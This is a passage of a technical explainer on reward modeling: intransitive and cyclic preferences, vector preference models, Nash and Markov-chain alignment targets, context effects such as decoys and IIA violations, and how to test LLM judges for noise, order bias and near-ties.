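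One plane is enough for any three responses if the vectors can have any length. The vectors (0.14, −0.20) for A, (1, 0) for B and (0, 2.94) for C exactly fit the preferences in the jokey-answer example, which no set of scores could. In the trained model, every vector has length 1, and the prompt determines how much weight each plane gets. These restrictions rule out that solution in a single plane, but adding a second plane with zero weight makes it possible again, because any length a vector doesn't need in the first plane can go into the second without affecting the preferences.

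The model computes A's vector from the prompt and A alone, so the vector is the same whichever response A is compared with. The rule for comparing vectors is also fixed. A response can therefore have an intrinsic value that consists of several numbers instead of a single score.

However, the individual numbers in the vector don't measure qualities such as accuracy or clarity. Rotating all the arrows by the same angle changes these numbers but leaves every prediction the same, just as adding a constant to every score does in a scalar model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that different planes could come to represent qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and style, but the training data records only which response won, so it doesn't link any plane to a particular quality.

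They also prove that the model can express any preferences among $n$ responses if each vector has $2n$ numbers. In the proof, half of each vector identifies the response, with a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere. The other half lists the response's log-odds against every response, divided by two. Because the vector simply contains a table of results, the theorem doesn't show that a short vector can predict results against new responses. The models in the experiments use vectors of between two and eight numbers.

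### Adding a score to the vector

A vector with few dimensions can fail to represent a response that is better than everything in a cycle. Suppose D joins A, B and C in the plane. The arrows for A, B and C point 120 degrees apart and add up to zero, so D's log-odds against the three responses also add up to zero, whatever D's direction or length. The three log-odds can't all be positive, so D can't beat all three responses.

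Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, solve this with the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, which gives each response both a score $r$ and a vector $v$:

$$s(A,B)=r(A)-r(B)+v_A^\top W v_B$$

Here $W$ is a skew-symmetric matrix like the one above. If D has a score of 2, the others have scores of 0, and D's vector points the same way as A's, then D beats A 88% of the time, B 95% and C 76%. The cycle among A, B and C is unchanged because their scores are equal. Each response keeps the same score and vector whichever response it is compared with.

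The General Preference Model can also do this with a second plane, as Huang and colleagues show. The first plane contains the cycle. In the second, A, B and C have the same arrow and D's arrow is a quarter turn away, which gives D log-odds of 1 against each of them.

They also claim that, however many planes the model has, some cycle leaves no room for a response that beats everything in it. Their proof considers only one arrangement, in which the cycle looks the same in every plane. Moving that cycle into a single plane makes room for the winner. The claim is true, however, if the model has to match the log-odds exactly. Suppose five responses are arranged in a circle, and each has log-odds of 1 against the next two and −1 against the other two. Matching these figures takes at least two planes, and with exactly two the five vectors must add up to zero, so no sixth response can beat all five.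 A third plane makes room for one that does. The added score is therefore convenient, but vectors can imitate it with enough planes.

### Splitting preferences into two parts

The hybrid model's design comes from a theorem about splitting log-odds into a transitive part and a cyclic part. Start with a pool of responses and average each response's log-odds against the whole pool, counting zero against itself. The difference between two responses' averages is the transitive part of their comparison. The cyclic part is whatever remains, and for each response it averages zero over the pool. For the jokey answer and its two rivals, the split looks like this:

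| Pair | Log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.20 | −0.71 | 0.91 |
| B over C | 2.94 | 2.03 | 0.91 |
| C over A | −0.41 | −1.32 | 0.91 |

The cyclic part is one third of the cycle sum for every pair, so it can be large even when the preferences don't form a cycle. The transitive part alone would rank B first, as Bradley–Terry training did. Adding the cyclic part puts A back ahead of B.

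The split between the transitive and cyclic parts also depends on which responses are in the pool. Without C, the transitive part for A over B is 0.20 and the cyclic part is zero. Because the transitive part is an average over rivals, the split doesn't separate a response's own quality from the effect of its rivals.

Training doesn't guarantee this split. The vector term is purely cyclic if the vectors average to zero, but Huang and colleagues measured an average of (0.13, −0.51) in one trained model, which has a length of 0.53 out of a possible 1. They acknowledge that the vectors may therefore capture some of the ranking that the score was supposed to capture.

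### Computing cost

Reading the text takes nearly all of the computation, so the useful measure is how many times the language model has to run to compare every pair among $K$ responses.

| Design | Runs for $K$ responses | Runs for 100 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | $K$ | 100 |
| Pairwise model, one order | $K(K-1)/2$ | 4,950 |
| Pairwise model, both orders | $K(K-1)$ | 9,900 |
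| General Preference Model | $K$ | 100 |
| Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model | $K$ | 100 |

The vector models still have to compare vectors, but this takes only a little arithmetic on a few numbers. A single comparison between a response's vector and a group's average vector gives the response's average log-odds against that group.

Zhang and colleagues use this average as the reward when they train a language model. This reduces the vectors to one number per response, which depends on the other responses in the group. If the group is A, B and C from the 120-degree cycle, the average vector is zero, so all three get the same reward.

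### What the experiments show

Zhang and colleagues tested cycles on four datasets of 216 to 363 examples each. They built the datasets from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses rated for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three responses that would form a cycle if the criterion changed between comparisons. For example, they might record A as better than B on honesty, B as better than C on helpfulness, and C as better than A on honesty or another criterion.

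The General Preference Model reached 100% accuracy on all four datasets, while the scalar models reached 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%. A strict ranking of three responses in a cycle gets at most two of the three comparisons right, so a scalar model can score at most 66.7%. Three of the four scalar results are close to that limit, although the paper describes scalar models as guessing at random on cycles.

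This experiment confirms that vectors can represent cycles and scores can't. It doesn't measure how often people's preferences form cycles, because the researchers created these by switching criteria. Each response's ratings also stayed the same throughout, so the cycles are no evidence that a response's value depends on the response it's compared with.

Huang and colleagues built similar cycles and added a fourth response that was better than the other three on every criterion. Models first learned that the fourth response wins, which raised accuracy from about 50% to 75%, and then learned the cycle. The hybrid model finished the first stage faster than a General Preference Model with four numbers per response and ended up more accurate. A version of that General Preference Model with only two numbers per response failed to learn the cycle, as the geometry would suggest.

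The other tests use ordinary benchmarks. The table gives the best average score for each design when the researchers trained it from Gemma-2B-it, a small language model from Google.

| Benchmark and source | Scalar | General Preference Model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues | 74.85% | 82.29% | not tested |
| RewardBench, Huang and colleagues | 79.76% | 80.99% | 82.20% |
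| RewardBench 2, Huang and colleagues | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |

The General Preference Model's lead over the scalar model on RewardBench fell from 7.44 points to 1.23 when Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison. Most of the change came from the scalar model, whose score rose by almost five points. With two numbers per response, the General Preference Model scored 80.33% in the original experiment and 80.99% in the repeat. The scalar baseline in the original experiment may have been weak.

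The hybrid model's lead on RewardBench 2 is also 1.23 points. But this benchmark tests whether a model ranks correct responses above incorrect ones, and a scalar model with accurate enough scores could do that perfectly. The lead may mean that the extra numbers help the model learn, but it can't show that the model benefited from representing cycles.

Huang and colleagues single out the hybrid model's score on the Ties subset, where several responses are correct, as evidence that the model handles complex preferences. It scored 39.22%, and the best competing model scored 38.24%. All the reported Ties scores are multiples of 1/102, so the difference is one item out of 102. The lead was also one item with the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

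Some of their other changes had effects nearly as large as the hybrid model's overall lead of 1.23 points. Removing the rule that vectors have length 1 lowered the average by 0.97 points in one Llama version and raised it by 0.58 in another. Without repeated training runs, it's hard to tell how much of the lead is luck.

When these reward models are used to train language models, which one does better depends on whether the benchmark corrects for response length. Zhang and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which an LLM judge compares a model's responses with those of GPT-4-turbo. After three rounds of training, language models trained with the General Preference Model had higher raw win rates than those trained with the scalar model in all four settings. Their responses were also longer, and their win rates were lower in all four once the benchmark corrected for length. In one setting, the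 raw rate was 48.25% with the General Preference Model and 44.20% with the scalar model, while the corrected rates were 37.74% and 42.21%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the vectors might reward comprehensive answers and that the correction penalizes these, but a reward model that had learned to favor length would produce the same pattern.

Huang and colleagues report better results after correcting for length, including 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0. To get them, they changed the weights of the two parts during training, multiplying the score difference by $1+1/\sqrt{t}$ and the vector term by $1-1/\sqrt{t}$ in round $t$. The vector term had no weight in the first round, 29% of its normal weight in the second and 42% in the third. In a separate test with the Llama-based model, this schedule gave 41.90%, compared with 40.62% for constant weights and 38.66% for a schedule that gave more weight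 to the vector term. These differences are modest, but they suggest that the ordinary score accounted for most of the benefit.

### What "best" means when every response loses to another

Once a reward model can represent cycles, a developer has to decide what the language model should aim for, since there may be no response that beats all the others. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* borrows an answer from game theory. It treats the language model as a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response a probability, and looks for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

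$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\text{ over }\pi')$$

A policy that solves this is a Nash equilibrium. When both players use it, neither can raise its win rate by switching to another policy.

In a cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three, a policy that always returns A wins only a third of the time against one that always returns C. A policy that picks among the three responses with equal probability wins half the time against any of them. Against A, for example, its chance of winning is one half when it returns A, one third when it returns B and two thirds when it returns C, which averages to one half. No opponent can beat this mixture more than half the time, so it is the equilibrium.

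If one response beats every other, the equilibrium always returns that response. In the example with the jokey answer, it would always return A, which the majority preferred in both comparisons, whereas fitted scores rank B first.

A Nash equilibrium takes annotators' preferences as given, whatever the reasons behind them, so it can also make their mistakes worse. In the earlier cycle caused by attractive formatting, C was the worst response but still beat A. The equilibrium returns A 29% of the time, B 17% and C 54%, so the worst response appears most often. Bradley–Terry scores fitted to equal numbers of each comparison would put A first.

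*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* argues that mixtures of responses represent diverse groups better. In its example, the combined preferences of three groups form a cycle. When the groups are nearly equal in size, a small change in those sizes can make a scalar system switch from always returning one response to always returning another, while the equilibrium's probabilities barely move. But the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model also prevents sudden jumps, because it makes the probabilities change smoothly with the scores. The two approaches therefore differ most when that penalty is weak or absent.

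Training towards the equilibrium doesn't require comparing every possible pair. At each step, the language model writes one response, and a blend of its current and original versions writes another, combining the probabilities from both versions as it writes. The preference model then estimates the chance that the first response wins. If that chance is above half, after allowing for the drift penalty, training makes the first response more likely.

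On a summarization task, an LLM judge preferred the best version of this method to ordinary reinforcement learning 59.8% of the time. The rate was 48.9% for training against only the latest version of the language model and 14.8% for training against only the original. The researchers say these results don't establish which approach is better, because the systems used different reward models and a fair comparison would need larger experiments.

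### A Markov chain as the target

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, propose replacing the game with repeated revision. Start with a response $x$ and draw a new one, $y$, with probability

$$P(x\to y)=\frac{\mu(y)\,e^{\ell(y,x)}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $\mu(y)$ is the original language model's probability of writing $y$, $\ell(y,x)$ is the log-odds of $y$ over $x$, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Repeating this revision from $y$ onward produces a Markov chain, a process in which the next step depends only on the current state. The target is the long-run share of time the chain spends on each response.

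For the two-in-three cycle, suppose the original model is equally likely to write A, B or C. From A, the chain moves to C 57% of the time, stays at A 29% and moves to B 14%. The same pattern holds from B and C, so the chain spends a third of its time on each response.

If one score per response fits the preferences, then $\ell(y,x)=r(y)-r(x)$, and the $r(x)$ term cancels. The chain then reaches its target in a single step. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty weight of 1 would produce the same target, and so would the Nash equilibrium with that penalty if it uses log-odds instead of win rates.

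The methods can stay close even when there is a cycle. For the formatting example, with an original model that is equally likely to write each response, they give these probabilities:

| Method, with a penalty weight of 1 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry scores | 41% | 28% | 31% |
| Nash equilibrium, using log-odds | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Markov chain | 39% | 28% | 33% |

With this penalty, the Nash equilibrium no longer returns the worst response most often. Koriyama and Liang prove that the Nash and Markov targets approach the same scalar answer, which scores each response by its average log-odds, as the largest cycle sum approaches zero. They illustrate this with a simulation of 20 abstract responses.

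The Markov chain requires a model that can write a new response given the current one, with the right probabilities. Developers build this model once and can then reuse it, whereas Nash training has to sample from a new blend of models as the language model changes.

Koriyama and Liang also suggest using the chain to revise responses for individual users. In their example, three people have different favorites among three responses, and their pooled preferences form a cycle. A person needs three draws on average to reach their favorite if they draw at random from the Nash mixture, and two if they always move to the response that most people prefer to the current one. But drawing at random without repeating a response also takes two on average, so this example doesn't show that using the preferences helps.

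## When the alternative shown changes the verdict

Scalar and vector models process each response separately, but annotators who compare responses see both, and one response may affect how they judge the other.

An evaluator depends on the comparison set if its assessment of the same response to the same prompt changes when the other responses shown change. This differs from dependence on the prompt, where the same response suits one question and not another. It also differs from cyclic preferences, since either can occur without the other.

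The dependence can take three forms. Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a carpet.

- An annotator gives an answer 6 out of 7 when it is alone, but 4 when it is beside an answer that also warns the reader to test the cleaner on a hidden patch.
- An annotator gives spelling little weight when one answer would ruin the carpet, and a lot of weight when both methods would work.
- An annotator prefers a short answer to a long one, but prefers the long one once a botched copy of it joins the set.

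### Judging alone and side by side

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) compared ratings of single responses with choices between pairs. They took 500 pairs of responses that the language model Alpaca-7B had written to a range of instructions. Thirteen crowdworkers rated the responses one at a time from 1 to 7. Thirteen others compared the pairs, choosing the better response or calling the two equal. Four people judged each item, and the main analysis combined the judgments of three of them. The researchers then converted the ratings into verdicts on pairs by counting the higher-rated response as the winner.

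| Verdicts from ratings and from direct comparison | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The same | 40.6% |
| Ratings gave a tie, comparison gave a winner | 27.5% |
| Ratings gave a winner, comparison gave a tie | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The methods disagreed on 59.4% of the pairs, but most of the disagreements involved a tie. When both methods picked a winner, they picked different ones about a third of the time.

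Much of the 59.4% disagreement could be ordinary noise rather than the effect of showing a second response. Bansal and colleagues also checked how well one person's choice matched the majority of three others who had compared the same pair, counting half a match when only one side called a tie. The match was 62.7%, and by the same scoring, ratings and comparisons match 63.1% of the time. Two combined verdicts should match more often than one person matches a group, so there may still be a real difference between the methods.

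In a closer test of that effect, annotators saw both responses together and rated each from 1 to 7. The verdicts from these ratings differed from those based on separate ratings in 58% of 500 comparisons. Both sets of ratings used the same scale, so a change of scale can't explain the difference. Bansal and colleagues don't say whether people or GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the paired ratings. They also don't report how often a second round of separate ratings would have disagreed with the first, so it is hard to tell how much seeing the other response mattered.

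Their explanation is that annotators focus on different qualities when rating than when comparing, especially if the responses are about equally good. The two responses' ratings differed by 1.58 points on average when both methods picked the same winner, and by 1.28 when the methods picked opposite winners. Noise would also produce this pattern, because random errors reverse small differences more easily than large ones.

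The annotators' written reasons are more informative. One instruction was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words that used the word "peeling" and named two people once each. One response was a short question about who is better at peeling oranges, and the other was a longer story about two people and an orange. Neither contained a blank. Two of the three people who compared the responses preferred the story, and one of them found the short question boring in comparison. The people who rated the responses separately gave the short question 4, 4 and 5, and the story 2, 1 and 2, because the story broke so many of the rules. Annotators seem to have checked a response against the instruction when they saw it alone, but against the other response when they saw both. But different people did the comparisons and the separate ratings, and three in each group is too few to rule out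 a difference in taste.

There is better evidence that reward models learned systematically different things from ratings and from pairwise choices. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its pairwise choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. People judged the picks against responses from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. When they compared the responses directly, the picks of the model trained on choices won 45.1% of the time and those of the model trained on ratings won 39.2%. When they rated each response separately, the order reversed, but the gap was less than a percentage point.

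The reversal was clearer in a repeat with a different network and GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge. The responses picked by the reward model trained on ratings led those picked by the model trained on comparisons by 47.7% to 42.0% when the judge rated responses, but trailed by 43.9% to 47.3% when the judge compared them. Random mistakes tend to average out in training, so they wouldn't give each reward model an advantage when the judge used the method it was trained on. But GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied both the training data and the verdicts, so the pattern may reflect that model's habits more than how people judge.

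In 1996 the psychologist Christopher Hsee proposed a general explanation for such reversals, called the evaluability hypothesis. It holds that some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison, so they count for more when a person sees two options than when they see one. In his best-known example, one music dictionary has 10,000 entries and looks new, while another has 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Among people who saw only one dictionary, those shown the one that looked new offered more. People who saw both offered more for the larger one. A torn cover is easy to judge on its own, but few people who saw only one dictionary would have known whether 10,000 entries is a lot.

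Completeness may work the same way in a language model's responses. An annotator who sees only one response may not know that its list of five side effects of a drug omits seven important ones, but would easily notice a typo. If so, the annotator learns something from the second response that was already true of the first.

### Weights that depend on the pair

A standard model of choice gives each option a list of features, multiplies every feature by a fixed weight, and adds up the results. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, cite an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman that doesn't fit this model. People were more willing to drive 20 minutes across town to save $5 on a $10 purchase than to save $5 on a $120 one, although the time and the money at stake are the same. Tversky later worked with Itamar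 Simonson on a model that keeps the features fixed but lets the weights change:

$$u(A\mid S)=w(S)\cdot t_A$$

Here $t_A$ is A's list of features, $w(S)$ is the list of weights that people use for the comparison set $S$, and the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the products.

Weights can shift without changing any winner. Suppose three answers to a question have these marks:

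| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| J | 2 | 0 |
| K | 1 | 2 |
| L | 0 | 4 |

Suppose an annotator compares three answers, J, K and L. K scores two marks higher than J on clarity and one mark lower on accuracy, and L differs from K in the same way. The annotator always gives clarity a weight of 1, but gives accuracy a weight of 1 when two answers are one mark apart on it and 1.75 when they are two marks apart. K then beats J by one point, and L beats K by one point. L would beat J by two points if the accuracy weight stayed at 1, but the heavier weight reduces its lead to 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. If these leads are log-odds, L beats J 62% of the time instead of 88%.

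The annotator ranks L first, K second and J third whichever weights apply, so the preferences don't form a cycle. But the cycle sum is 1.5 rather than zero, so no single score per answer can match the strengths of all three preferences. If the heavier weight were 2.5, J would beat L and the preferences would form a cycle.

The marks never change in this example, so it raises the question of whether a change in what counts is a change in value, on which Temkin and Muñoz disagree. The more pressing problem for a developer is that the same log-odds could come from annotators who disagree or who examine some pairs more closely than others.

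### How a third response misleads a reward model

The independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) has an exact form for choice probabilities. For any two sets $S$ and $S'$ that both contain A and B,

$$\frac{P(A\mid S)}{P(B\mid S)}=\frac{P(A\mid S')}{P(B\mid S')}$$

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows how easily text breaks this rule. Suppose a language model guesses a person's favorite pet, and half of all people prefer dogs while the other half prefer cats. If the options are "dog" and "cat", each gets 50% of the choices. If "feline" is added, the dog lovers still choose "dog", but the cat lovers split evenly between two words for the same animal. "Dog" still gets 50% and "cat" drops to 25%, so the ratio of "dog" to "cat" rises from 1 to 2.

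As with cycles, pooling people who disagree is enough to violate IIA, even if nobody's opinion of a response depends on the alternatives.

The violation can still ruin a reward model. For the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", Xu and colleagues collected mostly concise responses from GPT-3.5 and mostly more informative ones from GPT-4. They also used GPT-4 to simulate annotators, telling it 30% of the time to choose as someone who wanted a concise answer and 70% of the time as someone who wanted to learn more. The simulated annotators chose one of GPT-4's responses about 70% of the time.

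The researchers then trained a reward model on each of two versions of the data. Each query had one response from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4 in the first version, and one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4 in the second. They tested both models on new pairs. The model trained on pairs agreed with the simulated annotators about 70% of the time and almost always scored GPT-4's response higher. The model trained on sets of four agreed less than half the time and tended to score GPT-3.5's response higher.

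In a set of four, the concise response gets 30% of the choices, and the three informative ones share the other 70%, or about 23% each. A model that assumes IIA therefore scores the concise response log(30/23.3), or 0.25, higher than each of the others. It would then predict that 56% of annotators prefer the concise response when it is paired with an informative one, when only 30% do.

The same thing happens whenever the popular type of response makes up a larger share of the set than the share of annotators who prefer it. Here it makes up 75% of each set, but only 70% of annotators prefer it. So a language model that is good at writing what people like can make the problem worse. In one of their simulations, 60% of people prefer one type of response and the language model writes that type 80% of the time. The popular type makes up 66% of the responses on average in sets of four that contain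 both types, so training favors the other type.

This is why ordinary pairwise training is less affected. When a pair has one response of each type, the type that most people prefer gets more votes, because there is no third response to divide them.

Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could turn a choice from a larger set into several pairwise results, though they warn that this might have flaws too. It wouldn't help in the Oppenheimer example if the results only recorded that the chosen response beat each of the other three. For every 100 queries, the concise response would beat informative ones 30 × 3 = 90 times and lose to them 70 times, so it would again win, with 56% of those comparisons. Having annotators rank all the responses, as InstructGPT's annotators did, would fix the problem here. The 70% who want more information would rank all three informative responses above the concise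 one, so each informative response would beat it 70 to 30.

Some training methods misrepresent people's preferences even when they compare responses in pairs. Xu and colleagues examine one that uses the language model's probability of writing a response as that response's score, and aims to produce each kind of response as often as people prefer it. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea that the model can word in 10 ways, and 40% prefer an idea that it can word in 100 ways. To match the pairwise choices, each wording of the popular idea has to be 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the other. But the other idea has ten times as many wordings, so the model expresses the popular one only 13% of the time. Long messages can usually be worded in more ways than short ones, so Xu and colleagues expect this method to favor length. An ordinary reward model's scores don't also have to serve as probabilities,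 so the number of wordings doesn't distort them in this way.

GPT-4 made all of the experimental choices, and Xu and colleagues report results for a single prompt, though they say that other prompts gave similar results. The same arithmetic would apply to people, as long as they see the informative responses as near-substitutes.

### A correction for each rival

Seshadri and colleagues propose a model that allows for such effects without giving up scores altogether. In their context-dependent random utility model, each option has an intrinsic value plus a correction for every other option in the set:

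$$u(A\mid S)=v(A)+\sum_{Z\in S,\;Z\neq A}v(A\mid Z),\qquad P(A\mid S)=\frac{e^{u(A\mid S)}}{\sum_{Y\in S}e^{u(Y\mid S)}}$$

The correction $v(A\mid Z)$ is how much Z's presence raises or lowers A's value. If all the corrections are zero, the model satisfies IIA, and for pairs it is the Bradley–Terry model.

A model in which options can change each other's values can describe a decoy, an option that few people choose but that makes a similar, better option more attractive. Let A be a detailed answer with an intrinsic value of 0 and B a brief one with 0.4. If neither affects the other's value, A gets 40% of the choices. Now add C, a copy of A with an obvious mistake and an intrinsic value of −2. If C has no effect on the others, A gets 38% and B gets 57%. If C adds 0.8 to A's value by making A look careful, A gets 58% and B gets 39%, so C reverses their order even though hardly anyone chooses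 it.

A decoy effect is much stronger evidence than the "feline" example that judgments depend on the comparison set. If every person has a fixed ranking, anyone who picks A from all three would also pick it from A and B alone. Adding C therefore can't raise A's share, so pooling people with different rankings can't produce a rise from 40% to 58%. However, most research on the decoy effect concerns consumer products, and people annotating text may react differently to a botched response.

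*DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to options described by features, using a neural network that can also include corrections for groups of rivals. A group correction can express the compromise effect, in which a middling option gains appeal when it sits between two extreme ones. *DeepHalo* controls how large these groups can be, because the number of possible corrections grows quickly with group size. With ten options, one score each takes nine free parameters, and adding corrections for single rivals brings the total to 89. Allowing a separate value for every option in every possible set takes 4,097.

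A correction in one of these models doesn't prove that anyone's values shifted. Zhang, Wang and colleagues illustrate their method with invented market shares for soft drinks. Half the shoppers want a cola and half don't, and those who want a cola nearly always choose Pepsi over Coke. When only Coke and 7-Up are on offer, they split the market evenly. When Pepsi is added, Coke falls to 1% and 7-Up stays at 50%. Pepsi's presence hurts Coke compared with 7-Up, and the fitted model correctly reflects this. But shoppers with fixed rankings could produce all these shares.

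Seshadri and colleagues tested IIA on two surveys of how people around San Francisco travel to work and to the shops, and rejected it with a p-value of 10⁻⁷. Their model also predicted new choices better than a model that mixed several groups, each with fixed scores, which suggests that pooling a few types of traveler doesn't fully explain the violation. But travelers didn't get their options at random. Someone without a car has different options from someone with one, and may also have different tastes.

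### Why pairs can't settle it

Pairwise data is especially bad at separating intrinsic values from corrections. Suppose annotators choose B over A with log-odds of 0.4. B's intrinsic value might be 0.4 higher, or the two might have equal intrinsic values and B might gain 0.4 from being next to A. Both accounts predict the same choices. Seshadri and colleagues prove that choices from sets of a single size, such as pairs, never determine the model's values. With at least four options, choices from every pair and every set of three do determine them.

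Even then, the model needs a rule to separate the intrinsic values from the corrections, usually that each option's corrections to all the others average zero. An option's "intrinsic" value therefore depends partly on which other options the researchers included. Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out that the choices still show how much a set of rivals raises or lowers one option relative to another.

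The vector models from the previous section show how little pairs can tell us. In a compact version of their model, Seshadri and colleagues give each option a list $t$ of its own features and a list $c$ that describes its effect on others. A's value next to B is $t_A\cdot c_B$, so the log-odds of A over B are

$$t_A\cdot c_B-t_B\cdot c_A$$

If each list holds one number, this is $a_1b_2-a_2b_1$, the formula for the smallest General Preference Model. That model compares fixed vectors by a fixed rule, whereas here B changes how much A's features are worth. The two descriptions give the same equation for pairs, so no number of pairwise comparisons can distinguish them.

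### When a shift is a mistake

Letting the decoy change the verdict is clearly a mistake. A user will get either the detailed answer or the brief one, never the botched copy, and the copy provides no new information about which of the two is more useful. A reward model trained on these choices would overrate detailed answers because someone happened to include the copy in the set.

When the user will see several responses, however, it makes sense to judge each one partly by what it adds to the others. Xu and colleagues mention systems that suggest replies to a customer service agent, who sends one of them or writes another. If one suggestion already offers a refund, a second that offers the same refund in other words adds little, while a suggestion to send a replacement gives the agent a real choice. An annotator is right to mark down the second refund message, even though it would be perfectly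 good by itself, because the system's job is to provide a useful set.

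## How to test what a given model follows

Scalar reward models and LLM judges that rate responses one at a time don't need testing, because they score each response without the other as input. Pairwise preference models and LLM judges that read several responses together do need it, as do the annotators whose choices trained a scalar model. The scalar model turns those choices into one number per response, whether or not the annotators judged each response on its own.

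### Swapping the opponent

Take two responses, A and A′, and compare each with the same opponent, B. If each response has one Bradley–Terry score, then

$$\ell(A,B)-\ell(A',B)=\big(r(A)-r(B)\big)-\big(r(A')-r(B)\big)=r(A)-r(A')$$

If each response has a single score, B's score cancels when we subtract A′'s margin over B from A's margin over B, so A's advantage over A′ must be the same for every B. The advantage may vary with B if each response has several scores, or if a response's value depends on the response it is compared with.

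Suppose A is a good answer about getting red wine out of a carpet, and A′ is the same answer with several spelling mistakes. A wins 50% of the time against B, another good answer, while A′ wins 27%, so the mistakes lower A's log-odds of winning by 1. A wins 95% of the time against C, an answer whose advice would ruin the carpet, which is log-odds of about 3. With one score per response, the mistakes must lower the log-odds by 1 here too, so A′ should beat C 88% of the time. If A′ wins 94% instead, the mistakes lower the log-odds by only about 0.2, which means they affect the judge's choice less when the other answer is terrible.

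The calculation has to use log-odds because, even if one score explains everything, the mistakes lower the win rate by 23 points against B and by only 7 against C.

The log-odds prediction assumes logistic noise. A weaker prediction requires only that noise affect every pair equally. If A has a higher win rate than A′ against one opponent, it can't have a lower one against another. The jokey answer from earlier violates even this prediction. Against the plain answer, the jokey answer wins 55% of the time, while a copy of the plain answer would win 50%. Against the third response, the jokey answer wins 60% of the time, while the plain answer wins 95%. Those figures came from pooling annotators with different tastes, so a failed swap test doesn't show that anyone's values shift with the opponent.

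To rule out pooling, each annotator can judge all four pairs. Someone who chooses A over B and B over A′ ranks A above A′, so choosing A′ over C and C over A would contradict that ranking. Each person judges each pair only once, so nobody can repeat an answer from memory. Random choices would produce a contradiction one time in eight, so researchers should compare the observed rate with the rate expected from ordinary mistakes.

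The test also needs precise estimates of a judge's log-odds. Fifty verdicts on an evenly matched pair give a standard error of 0.28. The test combines four such estimates, which raises the error to 0.57, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 1.1 or more. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would take about 1,600 verdicts per pair. A pairwise preference model doesn't need repeated verdicts because it outputs the probability directly. An LLM judge that reasons in writing before its verdict still needs them, because its final probability depends on that reasoning, which varies between runs.

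### Noise, answer order and near-ties

The cycle sum from earlier needs only three pairs. The tester compares A with B, B with C, and C with A, then adds up the log-odds. Each comparison is run many times because judges often give inconsistent answers, and each response goes first half of the time. If the model follows one score per response, the sum should be zero, while the other readings allow any sum.

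In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same two responses 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict. If verdicts on all three pairs in a triple differed at that rate, judging each pair once would produce a cycle about 12% of the time, even when the majority verdicts contained none.

The unstable verdicts were concentrated on a few questions. The median rate of unstable verdicts per question was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge exceeded 20% on eight questions. The majority of 11 verdicts matched the majority of all 50 about 95% of the time. If every question had the average rate, they would have matched more than 99% of the time.

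Setting the temperature to zero reduced the rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. This makes testing cheaper, but it also hides how strong a preference is, because a judge that barely prefers one response may then pick it every time. Yagubyan also found that rewording the instructions changed the majority verdict in five of 20 cases, so a result for a model with one prompt may not hold with another.

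Answer order needs a separate control. Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini favored the first response on 21 of the 29 questions. But each pair contained one response from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o, so the judge may have preferred its own writing, as the paper acknowledges. If the order was random in each trial, as intended, a preference for the first position would have helped both responses equally.

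Researchers often run each comparison in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts disagree. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, measured how often this method violates transitivity. Llama-3.1-70B's verdicts did so in 7.2% of sets of four responses and 15.2% of sets of five. A set of four contains four triples and a set of five contains ten, so both figures are consistent with violations in just under 2% of triples.

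Most of those violations weren't cycles. The count includes cases where A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C. A judge with limited precision can easily produce these even when each response has a fixed score. When the researchers instead added up the judge's probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie across both orders and took the most probable result, the violation rates fell to 1.9% and 4.4%. So most of the apparent intransitivity came from the way the first method handled uncertain verdicts.

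Near-ties are a problem even without an official tie option. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, explain why with the Bradley–Terry model. If the better response leads by $\Delta$, then

$$\log\sigma(\Delta)-\log\sigma(-\Delta)=\Delta$$

so the expected verdict is $e^\Delta$ times as likely as the opposite one. With a lead of 0.2, the expected verdict is only 1.2 times as likely, and a judge with perfectly stable scores will often contradict itself. With a lead of 3, it is 20 times as likely, and a reversal is strong evidence that something is wrong.

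Six judge models compared pairs of passages from a set of 200 school reading passages, which teachers had ranked by how easy they were to understand, and pairs of essays from a set of 200 graded student essays. Each judge compared every pair in both orders. GPT-5.4-mini picked the same passage both times in 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the furthest quarter. Gemma-3-4B did so in only 22% of all passage pairs and GPT-5.4-nano in 78%, but their overall rankings matched the teachers' almost equally well, with rank correlations of 0.68 and 0.69.

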